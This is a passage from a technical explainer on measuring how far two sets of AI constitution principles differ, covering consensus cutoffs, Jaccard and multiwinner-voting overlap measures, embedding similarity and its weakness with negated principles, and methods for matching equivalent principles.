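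This made the selected set depend on more than the votes. A statement containing three ideas used three of the 95 places, so a rerun whose top statements contained more ideas could have selected fewer statements. The team also considered matching the number of principles in Anthropic's constitution (58) instead of the number of ideas. If that had produced the top 58 of the 75 public principles, the two versions of the public constitution would have had a Jaccard index of 0.77, even though they came from the same votes.

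Anthropic's own account of the project describes the rule more loosely, as a threshold of consensus within both groups, which taken literally is a different rule. Suppose the threshold were 80% in each group. A statement with 82% agreement in both groups would pass, but its product of 0.67 would fall below the 0.723 cutoff. A statement with 97% agreement in one group and 76% in the other would fail the 80% threshold, but its product of 0.74 would pass the cutoff. Someone repeating the process from the looser description could therefore select a different set of statements from the same votes.

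The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), Anthropic's partner in 2023, has since helped other communities write constitutions using a framework described in its *Community Models*. The framework includes only principles with "high support across every group" but doesn't give a number for "high". Anyone comparing two such constitutions would need to know what cutoff each community used.

### Making the comparison less dependent on the cutoff

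The simplest remedy is to publish the scores and vote counts of statements just above and below the cutoff. A reader who sees how close the law and uncertainty principles were in both runs will not mistake the swap between them for a change in public opinion. Two standard errors on either side of the cutoff is a reasonable range to show. For Collective Constitutional AI, that range would have been consensus scores from about 0.62 to 0.83.

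An evaluator can also vary the cutoff and calculate the overlap each time. In the running example, moving the cutoff by one place changes the overlap substantially.

| Principles selected in each run | In both sets | Shared fraction | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Selecting six principles instead of five would include both the law and uncertainty principles in each run and double the Jaccard index. The runs still differ on the accessibility and medical advice principles at every size in the table, so those differences do not come from near ties. The evaluator should choose the range of sizes before seeing the results, because otherwise they could use the same votes to claim an index of 0.25 or 0.60.

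Boehmer and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when they studied how fair elected committees are to groups of voters. Using votes from a 2022 participatory budgeting election in Warsaw's Praga-Północ district, they estimated what percentage of committees of each possible size would meet each of two fairness conditions. The percentages sometimes changed sharply when the size changed only slightly. They note that earlier experiments typically used a single hand-picked size.

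The third remedy is to measure how much public endorsement would be lost if the convener adopted the other run's set. Using the votes from one run, the evaluator adds up the endorsement rates in each set and takes the difference between the totals. Under menu A, replacing the law principle (rate 80) with the uncertainty principle (rate 78) lowers the total by two points. Under menu B, the opposite replacement also lowers it by two points, from 79 to 77 for the principle exchanged. Averaged over five principles, each loss is 0.4 points. If "be brief" had replaced the law principle, the total under menu A would have fallen by 35 points, but the Jaccard index would have been the same.

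A small loss for the public as a whole can hide a larger loss for part of it. Suppose that two-thirds of voters belong to one opinion group and a third to another. The law principle has 90% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, and the uncertainty principle has 80% and 74%. The overall rates are still 80% and 78%. But replacing the law principle with the uncertainty principle lowers support by ten points in the larger group and raises it by 14 in the smaller, and the group-aware consensus rises from 0.54 to 0.59. Evaluators should therefore calculate the loss for each group, as well as the loss in the score the convener used to select principles.

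The method has a more serious limit when a principle was on only one menu. Nobody voting on menu A gave an opinion on "give medical advice", so the votes from that run can't be used to calculate the endorsement lost by adopting it. Taking the missing rates from menu B gives a loss of four points for the whole set, or 0.8 per principle. That looks negligible, even though the new set reverses the instruction on medical advice. Endorsement lost measures how acceptable the other set would be to voters, so a low figure is not evidence that two models would behave alike.

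### Overlap between elected committees

Researchers who study multiwinner voting, in which voters elect several candidates at once, also compare selected sets, which they call committees. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) applied 14 voting rules to the same simulated votes and measured how much the resulting committees differed, from 0 for identical committees to 1 for committees that differ as much as their size allows. If each committee includes no more than half the candidates, the difference between two committees is one minus the fraction of members they share.

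One of the rules, Bloc, elects the candidates with the most approvals, which is how the convener in the running example selects principles. A Borda rule awards points according to each voter's full ranking. In elections with seven candidates, the committees chosen by these two rules differed by an average of 0.248, roughly a quarter of the possible difference, even though the candidates and the voters' preferences were the same. Bloc differed by only 0.021 from E Pluribus Hugo, an elimination rule in which voters divide a point among the candidates they approve. The two most dissimilar rules, sequential Chamberlin–Courant and Minimax Approval, differed by 0.813, more than the 0.714 between any rule's committees and randomly chosen ones. A test of two menus should therefore use the same selection rule for both, or the evaluator may attribute a difference caused by the rule to the menus.

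Caiata and colleagues count the candidates that both committees include and those that both leave out, then rescale the count. Without the rescaling, a long menu would make almost any two sets look similar. If two runs each selected 75 statements from a menu of 275 and had none in common, they would still appear to agree on 45% of the menu, because both left out the same 125 statements. Adding unpopular statements to the menu would raise that figure further. The Jaccard index avoids this because it ignores statements in neither set.

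All of these measures treat two different candidates as wholly different, however similar they are. *An Experimental Comparison of Multiwinner Voting Rules on Approval Elections* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "rather radical approach" and proposes comparing candidates by who approves them. One version of the method measures the distance between two candidates as the share of voters who approve one but not the other. It then pairs the members of two committees to minimize the total distance. Replacing a candidate with one who has almost the same supporters therefore adds very little to the distance between the committees.

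For AI principles, this works only if the same people have voted on both statements, and it can be badly wrong about opposite statements. If the same voters had given "do not give medical advice" 82% and "give medical advice" 81%, the distance between the two, meaning the share of voters who agreed with just one, could be no more than 37%. Under menu A, the distance between the principles on the law and on uncertainty could be as high as 42%. The method might therefore treat contradictory instructions as closer substitutes than two compatible principles.

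Low overlap does not show that one set represents the public worse. Boehmer and colleagues found that the committees meeting their fairness conditions tend to differ greatly from one another, even in elections where few committees meet them. The weaker condition, justified representation, requires that whenever a group of voters is large enough to deserve a seat and all approve of the same candidate, at least one of them approves of someone on the committee.

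With five places, a group must make up at least 20% of the voters to deserve one. Since 94% of voters under menu A agree with "tell the truth", any five statements that include it would meet the condition, even if the other four were the least popular on the menu. Half of the 252 possible sets of five include it. When voters agree this broadly, many selections are defensible, and a convener whose rerun produces a different set may have no grounds for calling either one a mistake.

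## Comparing meaning with text embeddings

The set measures treat two differently worded principles as different unless someone has merged them by hand. Counting shared words is a simple way to count such principles as partly similar. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auto-TA* to test whether software that extracts themes from interviews gives the same themes on every run. They calculated the share of each set's words that also appear in the other and averaged the two shares, then did the same with pairs of neighboring words.

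For single principles in the running example, the word count scores two opposite principles as more similar than two that mean nearly the same thing. "Be easy to use for people with disabilities" and "be accessible to disabled users" share only "be" and "to", so they score (2/8 + 2/5)/2, or 0.33. "Do not give medical advice" and "give medical advice" score (3/5 + 3/3)/2, or 0.80. Text embeddings can capture the similarity between "accessible" and "easy to use for people with disabilities", but they are much less reliable on the medical pair.

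### From a sentence to a similarity score

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. Texts that the model treats as similar get lists that are close together. The model splits the text into words and word fragments, called tokens, and computes a list of numbers for each token based on that token and the ones around it. It then combines these lists into one, often by averaging them. A given model's combined list has the same length whether the text is three words or a paragraph. *High-Level Text Preprocessing for Semantic Similarity Analysis of Discursive Texts* (Albayrakoglu and Aydin, 2026) compared eight models, whose lists contained 384 or 768 numbers.

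Developers train these models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a sentence and its paraphrase. Training moves the embeddings of paired texts closer together and those of mismatched texts further apart, so what counts as similar depends on the training pairs. For example, a model trained on paraphrases will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026). Training a model to find text on the right topic likewise does little to separate "give medical advice" from its opposite.

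The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If embeddings had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have length 5 and their cosine would be 24/25, or 0.96. Cosines range from −1 to 1. Opposite demands usually score close to 1 rather than −1, because they concern the same topic and use many of the same words.

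The scale also differs between models. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) measured the cosine similarity of sentence pairs that people had rated as almost unrelated. Most models gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but E5 models gave cosines between 0.6 and 1. A cosine of 0.75 can therefore indicate a close relation in one model and almost none in another.

### Two ways to score whole sets

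Evaluators usually embed each principle separately, partly because many models cut off long texts. The models that Albayrakoglu and Aydin used have limits of 100 to 512 tokens, while 75 principles of 12 tokens each would total 900. The evaluator then has to turn many embeddings into one score.

One method is to average the embeddings in each set, number by number, and take the *cosine of the two averages*. The other is the *mean best match*. For each principle in set A, the evaluator finds the highest cosine it has with any principle in set B and averages these values. The evaluator then does the same from B to A and averages the two results. If A has m principles and B has n, the formula is

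S(A, B) = ½ × [ (1/m) × Σₐ max_b cos(a, b) + (1/n) × Σ_b maxₐ cos(a, b) ]

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a distance of this kind, called Chamfer distance, to compare sequences of sentences. Both directions are needed when the sets differ in size. If a constitution's three principles all come from a list of 75, each has a perfect match, and the score from the constitution to the list is 1. If different principles have a cosine of 0.3, the score from the list to the constitution is only 0.33, and S is 0.66.

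One principle can serve as the best match for several others, which a one-to-one pairing would prevent.

### Why averaging hides change

Suppose two sets of n principles have none in common, every embedding has length 1, and the embeddings of any two different principles have cosine r. Dividing a sum by n does not change its direction, so the cosine between the two sets' average embeddings equals the cosine between the sums of their embeddings.

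Multiplying the two sums together gives n² pairs of principles, one from each set, and each pair contributes r. The total is n²r. Multiplying one sum by itself gives n pairs of a principle with itself, which contribute 1 each, and n(n − 1) pairs of different principles, which contribute r each. The squared length of each sum is therefore n + n(n − 1)r. Dividing the product by the squared length gives

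cosine of averages = n²r / (n + n(n − 1)r) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.3, two sets with nothing in common score 0.68 if each has five principles and 0.97 if each has 75, even though the individual principles are no more alike. The score rises because averaging cancels much of what is distinctive about each principle and keeps what they all share.

The same calculation works for sets that share some principles.

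| Share of principles in common | Cosine of averages, 5 principles | Cosine of averages, 75 principles | Mean best match, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.970 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.982 | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.994 | 0.86 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

For sets of 75, the score ranges only from 0.97 when every principle is replaced to 1 when none are, and replacing one principle lowers it by 0.0004. Mean best match scores cover much more of the scale. They do not depend on n in this simplified case, although in practice a larger set has more chances for an accidental close match.

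Averaging is even less informative about reversals. Suppose the second set contains the reverse of every principle in the first, and each reversal has a cosine of 0.9 with its original and 0.3 with every other principle. The cosine of the averages is 0.95 for sets of five and 0.996 for sets of 75. The reversed set would score higher than a set about entirely different things. Mean best match would also give a high score, 0.90.

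Some pairs of real principles are more similar than others. In general, the cosine between the two sets' average embeddings equals the average cosine between principles from different sets, divided by the geometric mean of the average cosines within each set (counting each principle's cosine of 1 with itself). For large sets, this ratio approaches 1 whenever the principles in one set resemble those in the other about as much as they resemble one another. This tends to happen when both sets cover the same mix of topics, as two constitutions for an AI system usually would.

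Albayrakoglu and Aydin compared the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entries on virtue ethics, deontological ethics and consequentialism, which are rival theories of how people should act. They embedded each sentence and averaged the embeddings for each entry. Across eight models, the cosine similarities between entries ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

Albayrakoglu and Aydin suspected that the entries looked alike partly because each one discusses rival theories. They removed these passages by hand, along with headings, references and names, and condensed some arguments to their conclusions. This cut 61% of the words, but the average cosine similarity for each pair of theories fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. They attribute the remaining high scores to vocabulary that all three theories share.

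They preferred averaging to taking the mean cosine over every pair of sentences, because most sentence pairs in long documents are unrelated and would dominate that mean. This problem does not affect mean best match, which uses only the closest pairs. The cosine of averages is still a quick way to check for a change of topic. A low score for two large sets is good evidence that the mix of topics changed, but a high score is weak evidence that the principles stayed the same.

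### The effect of shared wording

Rewriting statements as instructions can raise their similarity score without changing their content. "AI should be respectful" and "AI should be creative" share three of five distinct words, a Jaccard index of 0.60. Under Huang and colleagues' template, both would begin "Choose the response that is most" and share six of eight distinct words, which raises the index to 0.75. Comparing only the adjectives would give an index of 0.

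Embeddings are sensitive to word overlap. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested nine configurations of seven embedding models on pairs of short instructions, some sharing many words and others few. All nine almost always gave higher cosines to the pairs with more shared words, whether or not the two instructions had the same meaning.

A shared template raises r in the formula for averages. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the similarity of two unrelated sets of five principles rises from 0.68 to 0.88 on the cosine of averages and from 0.30 to 0.60 on mean best match. Using a different template in each run can make unchanged principles look less similar. An evaluator who compared original statements from one run with reworded principles from another would measure the effect of the rewording as well as the effect of the menu.

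### How embeddings score reversals

Cao took sentences from a standard test of text similarity and used software to negate them. One original was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity." People rated its similarity to the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. Across nine models, the original's cosine with the paraphrase ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and its cosine with the negated sentence ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. The original was closer to its negation than to its paraphrase in eight of the models, and equally close to both in the ninth.

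The results over the whole dataset were less extreme, but negated sentences still had cosines between 0.6 and 1 in every group. The original sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence about half the time when people had rated the two sentences as only roughly equivalent, and still about 23% of the time when they had rated them as close paraphrases.

On a harder test, a model has to pick the correct paraphrase from three sentences that combine negation with words of opposite meaning, so guessing would score 33% on average. The eight recent models that Cao tested averaged 59%, and two widely used older models scored 31% and 35%. A larger model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, scored 82%, so the weakness varies considerably between models.

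Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted "not" into some copies of a sentence and "a" or "the" into others, then compared how far each insertion moved the embedding. They measured the overlap between the two distributions of cosines, which is 0 if the distributions are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. On English texts, the MPNET model had overlaps of 0.95 to 0.98, so adding "not" moved the embedding almost as far as adding an article did. The LaBSE model distinguished the two kinds of insertion better, with overlaps of 0.35 to 0.56. Keuren and colleagues placed the words at random, so many of the resulting sentences were ungrammatical, and the models might handle natural negations differently.

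Longer sentences made negation harder to detect. LaBSE's overlap was 0.36 on short English sentences from the web and 0.56 when the researchers included longer ones from the same source. Kersting and colleagues give only one example of this problem, a long sentence about research grants. In the SONAR model, changing "may be available" to "may not be available" gave a cosine of 0.98, while changing it to "may very well be available" gave a lower cosine of 0.96. If a principle combines several ideas, an embedding comparison could therefore miss a reversal of one of them. Splitting the principle into separate sentences before embedding would make the reversal easier to find.

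Embeddings can also make the opposite error and place statements with the same meaning too far apart. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of how rewording medical questions affects AI models, found that paraphrases involving negation were farther from the originals than any other type, even though the clinical meaning was the same. The embeddings came from BioClinicalBERT, a model for clinical text. A model like this might place "do not withhold information" too far from "share information". Subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot correct both errors.

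### Testing with word overlap held equal

Reversals usually share more words with the original than paraphrases do, because a reversal can add or remove just one word while a paraphrase may replace nearly all of them. In Frias's material, the Jaccard index with the original's words was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full rewrites that kept the meaning. A test that compares reversals with paraphrases can therefore make a model look unable to recognize negation when it is mainly responding to shared words.

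To separate the two effects, Frias wrote four versions of each original instruction, combining the same or opposite meaning with similar or different words. He reported the results as an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen pair with opposite meanings. A score of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that pairs with opposite meanings always have the higher cosine.

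Suppose three paraphrase pairs have cosines of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78, and three reversal pairs have cosines of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.75. The paraphrase pair scores higher than the reversal pair in four of the nine possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 4/9, or 0.44.

When Frias compared natural reversals with full rewrites, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and at most 0.04 in the others. With word overlap held equal, the nine configurations scored from 0.44 to 0.815 on the same material. The best two, from the BGE and mxbai families, reached 0.79 to 0.90 at separating reversals from paraphrases with equal word overlap. Of the ten models Cao tested, an mxbai model was also the best at choosing a close paraphrase over a simple negation.

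Frias's study is small, with ten pairs in each category for each of two tasks, one annotator and one author. A single AI model generated the short software and clinical instructions. The highest score, 0.90, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 1. The figures are better evidence that models differ than of any one model's exact performance.

They do support a partial defense of embeddings. Cao's comparison has the same imbalance in wording, because his software changed only the negation while the paraphrases used other words. Some of the apparent insensitivity to negation may therefore come from the test. Keuren and colleagues inserted one word in both conditions, so the imbalance cannot explain their results for MPNET.

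The defense is also of limited help to someone comparing constitutions, who cannot choose how many words the principles share. In the running example, the reworded accessibility principles share few words (Jaccard index 0.18), while the reversed medical principles share many (0.60). This is the combination that produced AUROCs near 0.

### Models that take account of stance

Researchers are trying to make embeddings reflect whether a text is for or against something. Cao gives more weight to the numbers in an embedding that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. With 200 training examples from the harder test, this raised the recent models' average score from 59% to 74%. The evaluator can use the reweighted embeddings to look for reversals and the original ones to compare topics.

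In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) trained models to find arguments that support or attack a given claim. Before training, 39.7% of the arguments Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned were on the right topic but took the wrong side, even though the request specified the side. Training reduced this to 2% on held-out arguments from the same dataset.

It also made the model more likely to return arguments that took the right side on the wrong topic. On another set of arguments, the share of such results rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Sparacino and colleagues call this "topical collapse" and found that more varied training data could reduce it in sufficiently powerful models. In a comparison of constitutions, a model with this problem might match "do not give medical advice" with "do not help break the law" because both are prohibitions.

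*From Argumentation to Deliberation* (2025) proposes a more explicit representation. It lists the concepts relevant to a debate and gives each argument a value of −1 (against), 0 (neutral) or 1 (in favor) for each concept. For the concepts "giving medical advice" and "accessibility", the two medical principles would be (−1, 0) and (1, 0), with a cosine of −1. Both accessibility principles would be (0, 1), with a cosine of 1. An evaluator would want these results, but someone must choose the concepts and assign the values correctly. If medical advice were left off the list, the vectors would not show that the two medical principles are opposed.

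### What this means for the running example

Suppose, in keeping with these findings, that an ordinary embedding model gives the accessibility principles a cosine similarity of 0.85 and the medical ones 0.92. Suppose it also gives "admit when unsure" and "tell the truth" a similarity of 0.50, and all other pairs of different principles 0.30.

| Principle | Best match in the other set | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
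| Tell the truth (A and B) | Tell the truth | 1.00 |
| Protect privacy (A and B) | Protect privacy | 1.00 |
| Be easy to use for people with disabilities (A) | Be accessible to disabled users | 0.85 |
| Be accessible to disabled users (B) | Be easy to use for people with disabilities | 0.85 |
| Do not give medical advice (A) | Give medical advice | 0.92 |
| Give medical advice (B) | Do not give medical advice | 0.92 |
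| Do not help break the law (A) | No close match | 0.30 |
| Admit when unsure (B) | Tell the truth | 0.50 |

The best-match similarity averages 0.81 from menu A to menu B and 0.85 from B to A, so the mean best match is 0.83. The cosine similarity between the two menus' average embeddings is 0.92. The Jaccard index for the same two sets was 0.25.

Some of the increase is justified because it comes from the match between the accessibility principles, but the wrong match between the medical principles contributes more. If the medical principles had a cosine of 0.30, as most unrelated principles do, the mean best match would be 0.71. Setting a minimum cosine for matches would not solve the problem, since any cutoff that accepted the accessibility pair would also accept the medical pair.

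### Checks before using an embedding score

The evaluator should first remove any template wording from both sets, or compare the statements as they were before rewording. Words that determine whether a principle favors or opposes something must stay. If one principle begins "Choose the response that is most" and another begins "Choose the response that is least", removing both openings could leave the same adjective and make opposite principles match perfectly.

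The next check is to add pairs of principles whose relation is already known. For each principle in a sample, someone can write the same four kinds of variant that Frias used.

| Variant of "Do not give medical advice" | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same demand | Do not provide medical advice | Leave questions about illness to doctors |
| Opposite demand | Give medical advice | Tell users how to treat their symptoms |

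The AUROC for similarly worded variants shows whether the model can tell a reversal from a paraphrase at all. Comparing opposite demands in similar words with the same demands in different words tests the harder case from the running example. If reversals often score as high as paraphrases, the evaluator should report the result as similarity of topic, not agreement. Ten principles are enough to reveal a complete failure, but Frias's wide confidence interval suggests that choosing between two reasonably good models requires more.

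Trying several embedding models shows how much the result depends on the model. In Albayrakoglu and Aydin's study, the cosine between virtue ethics and deontological ethics ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 across eight models. Yet in all eight, this pair was the least similar, and deontological ethics and consequentialism were the most similar. The order of several comparisons may therefore be more reliable than any single score. Agreement between models is less reassuring about reversals, because many models share the same weakness.

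Finally, someone should read the closest pairs. Two sets of 75 principles produce 5,625 cosines, but at most 150 of these are between a principle and its best match in the other set. Sorting the best matches from highest cosine to lowest puts many contradictory ones near the top, such as "do not give medical advice" paired with "give medical advice", and a reader would easily notice them.

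## Matching principles that say the same thing

*Matching* is the pairing of principles in one set with principles in another that mean the same thing. An evaluator can read the closest pairs, mark those that match, and count them instead of averaging their cosines. The evaluator can then use the set measures without treating every rewording as a new principle, and other people can check the list of marked pairs.

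In the running example, the result depends on which pairs the evaluator accepts.

| Pairs accepted | Matches | Share of each set matched | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording only | 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Also the two accessibility principles | 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Also the two principles on medical advice | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The two sets have three matches. The accessibility pair counts as a match because it is a rewording, but the medical pair doesn't because one principle reverses the other. Wrongly counting the reversal as a match would raise the Jaccard index by 0.24, more than the 0.18 gained by correctly counting the rewording. Reversals should therefore be reported separately from matches. These sets have three matches, one reversal and one principle each without a partner.

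### From pairs to a score

With five principles a side, anyone can do this by eye. Longer constitutions need a fixed procedure:

1. Split every principle that contains several ideas into single ideas.
2. Score each possible pair, with one idea from each set, for how nearly the two say the same thing.
3. Assign partners so that no idea has more than one.
4. Reject any pair whose score is below a threshold.
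5. Count the matched and unmatched ideas in each set.

Researchers usually report the counts as precision, recall and F1, which they designed for testing a new list against a reference list. *Precision* is the share of the new list that has a match in the reference. *Recall* is the share of the reference that has a match in the new list. *F1* is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

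If the lists contain m and n items and M pairs match, F1 simplifies to 2M/(m + n). *ListQA* (2026), a test of how well language models recall lists of facts, gives an example in which a model named two items, both correct, from a reference list of four. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, F1 is 0.67 and the Jaccard index is 0.50. F1 is higher than the Jaccard index unless both are 0 or 1, so the choice of measure alone can make two constitutions look more or less alike.

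When an evaluator compares the results from two menus, neither set is the reference, so precision and recall are the shares of each set that have a match in the other. Swapping the sets swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. For a constitution of three principles taken from a list of 75, precision is 1 and recall is 0.04. Their ordinary average is 0.52, but F1 is 0.08.

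### Assigning partners

Suppose each set has two principles, with these similarities:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| a2 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

*Greedy* matching goes through set A in order and matches each principle with the most similar one left in set B. It matches a1 with b1, which leaves a2 with b2, and the average similarity is 0.60. Pairing a1 with b2 and a2 with b1 raises the average to 0.825. At a threshold of 0.7, greedy matching gives one match and the second pairing gives two.

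The greedy result also depends on the order of the list. If a2 is matched first, it pairs with b1, a1 pairs with b2, and the average is 0.825. Sorting a constitution alphabetically could therefore change its measured overlap with another one. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026), which compares sets of free-text notes, points out that greedy matching does not guarantee the highest total similarity, while the *Hungarian algorithm* does. The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of items, but 75 cubed is only about 422,000, so a computer can match two constitutions almost instantly.

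The set of pairs with the highest total score is not always the most sensible. Suppose a1 and b1 score 0.95, a2 and b2 score 0.50, and the crosswise pairs, a1 with b2 and a2 with b1, score 0.72 and 0.71. The straight pairing has the higher total, 1.45 against 1.43, but only one of its pairs passes a threshold of 0.7. If the evaluator sets scores below 0.7 to zero before assigning partners, the crosswise pairing has the higher total, 1.43 against 0.95, and gives two matches. *ListQA* filters out weak pairs this way when it scores by word overlap. Filtering first can break up a nearly perfect match to gain two doubtful ones, which favors a finding of stability. An evaluator can avoid the worst cases by pairing identically worded principles first, then running the algorithm on the rest.

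Some researchers add up similarities instead of applying a threshold. *TCellAlign* (2026), which compares lists of cell types, pairs the items with the Hungarian algorithm, adds up the pairs' cosines, and divides the sum by the length of each list in turn to get *soft precision* and *soft recall*. Their harmonic mean is *soft F1*. In the running example, the cosines assumed earlier add up to 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.85 + 0.92 + 0.30 = 4.07. Both lists have five items, so all three scores are 4.07/5, or 0.81.

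Soft scores have no threshold, so a small change in one cosine cannot add or remove a whole match. But the reversal counts as 0.92 of a match here, and the unrelated principles on the law and on uncertainty add another 0.30. Better pair scores would fix both errors. *SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, scores pairs out of 4, so a score of 2 counts as half a match. If a careful reader gave 4 to the truth, privacy and accessibility pairs and 0 to the other two, soft F1 would be 12/20, or 0.60, the same as the correct count gives.

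### What counts as one principle

One of the 75 public principles from 2023 is to choose the response that is "most kind, honest, objective, and helpful". One of Anthropic's 58 is to choose the "most helpful, honest, and harmless" response. An evaluator who compares these principles whole counts either one match or none. Splitting them gives five different ideas, of which they share two, honesty and helpfulness, so the Jaccard index is 0.40 and F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

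A rule for partial overlap may give different answers depending on which principle is measured against which. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2025) compared themes that language models and clinical researchers had found in the same interviews. In one test, a model's theme matched a human theme if it covered more than half of the human theme's meaning. By that rule, the public's principle matches Anthropic's, because it covers two of Anthropic's three ideas, but Anthropic's does not match the public's, because it covers exactly half of the public's four.

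The way a team edits statements also affects the count. The public principle above combines three statements: one asked the AI to be kind, honest and helpful, another to be kind, honest and objective, and a third only to be kind. If Huang and colleagues had merged fewer statements, kindness might have been a separate principle, and the number of whole-principle matches could have changed even with the same votes. Splitting the principles in both sets into individual ideas removes most of this effect.

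Splitting has its own risks. It gives a principle with four ideas four times the weight of a principle with one, even if training treats them equally. A careless split can also turn an exception into a demand, so exceptions should stay with the rules they limit. For example, Anthropic's principle against offering medical advice adds that general questions about biology and medicine are acceptable. If an editor separates that permission from the rule, a judge might match it with "give medical advice" in another constitution.

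Repetition is also a problem. Huang and colleagues note that the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution. If the evaluator counts harmlessness as six ideas and the other set mentions it once, five of the six will have no match. Each set should therefore list each idea only once before matching begins.

### When one principle corresponds to several

Even after careful splitting, ideas rarely match one to one. Anthropic's constitution has four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialized backgrounds, with slightly different wording for audiences, traditions, education and economic conditions. If another constitution covered all of this in one sentence, one-to-one matching would leave three of the four unmatched. *Semantic F1 Scores* (2025) makes this objection to the Hungarian algorithm, which must discard one of two predictions that are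 equally close to the right answer. It proposes a score that resembles the mean best match used with embeddings but combines the two directions in a harmonic mean, so a low score in either direction has more effect.

However, if principles can share partners, a vague one can match almost anything. The public constitution includes a principle to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which a lenient judge could pair with every principle in another set. Reporting results both with and without shared partners makes the problem visible. In the non-Western example, one-to-one matching finds a partner for one of the four principles (25%), while *coverage*, the share with at least one acceptable counterpart, is 100%. Readers who see such a gap can check for repetition or vagueness.

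Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a similar view after reviewing 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis, in which researchers look for recurring ideas in texts such as interviews. A machine's theme may correspond to several human themes, and a human theme may have no counterpart. They still recommend one-to-one matching, but with additional measures, including coverage, the share of new themes with no human counterpart, and redundancy (the average similarity among themes within one list). High redundancy in a constitution would mean that some of its unmatched principles may only repeat others.

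Results from Moskalewicz and colleagues show how far the two kinds of matching can differ. Clinical researchers had found 12 themes in interviews with 24 hospital patients, and three language models analyzed the same transcripts. Two of the original researchers then compared each model's themes with the human themes under two rules. Under the *split* rule, a human theme counted as covered if all its parts appeared in the model's themes, even if scattered across several. Under the *single-theme* rule, one model theme had to cover more than half of the human theme. The match counts below are calculated from the paper's Jaccard indices for the single-theme rule, assuming each match pairs one human theme with one model theme.

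| Model | Themes found | Human themes covered (split rule) | Matches (single-theme rule) | Jaccard index | Share of the model's themes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 11 | 7 of 12 | 5 | 0.28 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 5 of 12 | 4 | 0.27 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0 of 12 | 3 | 0.21 | 60% |

GPT-4o fully covered none of the human themes, but three of its five themes each captured most of a human theme. It ranks last by coverage but first by the share of its own themes that matched. Claude is well ahead of Gemini under the split rule but almost level with it on the Jaccard index. The experts, themes and interviews were the same in every comparison, so these differences come entirely from the choice of rule and denominator.

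### How soft scores performed in tests

A test with known answers can show whether a matching method detects lost content. Khosravani, Huang and Trabelsi (2024), in *Enhancing Argument Summarization*, built one from two collections of debate arguments, ArgKP and Debate. Annotators had already linked the arguments to *key points*, short sentences that each state one main argument. For each topic, the researchers drew sets of arguments that covered 100%, 75% or 50% of the key points, keeping the number of arguments constant, and repeated each draw ten times. They then used several methods to estimate the coverage.

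Two of the methods used BLEURT and BARTScore, models that rate how well one text conveys another. These methods matched each argument to the key point with the highest rating, as an earlier study had done to calculate soft precision. The third used a language model the researchers had trained to decide whether an argument and a key point match.

| Method and collection | True coverage 100% | True coverage 75% | True coverage 50% |
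|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, ArgKP | 66% | 61% | 56% |
| BARTScore, ArgKP | 60% | 59% | 58% |
| Trained matcher, ArgKP | 83% | 77% | 65% |
| BLEURT, Debate | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| BARTScore, Debate | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| Trained matcher, Debate | 82% | 77% | 70% |

On the Debate collection, removing half the key points lowered the BLEURT estimate by only two points and raised the BARTScore estimate. An evaluator using either method could have judged the set stable despite this loss. The trained matcher was more sensitive to the loss but still understated it. Its estimate fell by 18 points on ArgKP and 12 on Debate, when the true fall was 50.

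In a test on real output, soft F1 was also highest for the summary that covered the fewest key points. Khosravani and colleagues compared three automatic summaries of ArgKP that covered 60%, 58% and 45% of the key points, and the last scored highest whether BLEURT or BARTScore supplied the ratings. This doesn't prove an error, because this version of soft F1 was meant to reflect more than coverage, including validity and informativeness. But the summary was also the most redundant of the three, and Khosravani and colleagues concluded that a single score could not explain why one summary was better than another. They recommend measuring coverage, redundancy, length and quality separately.

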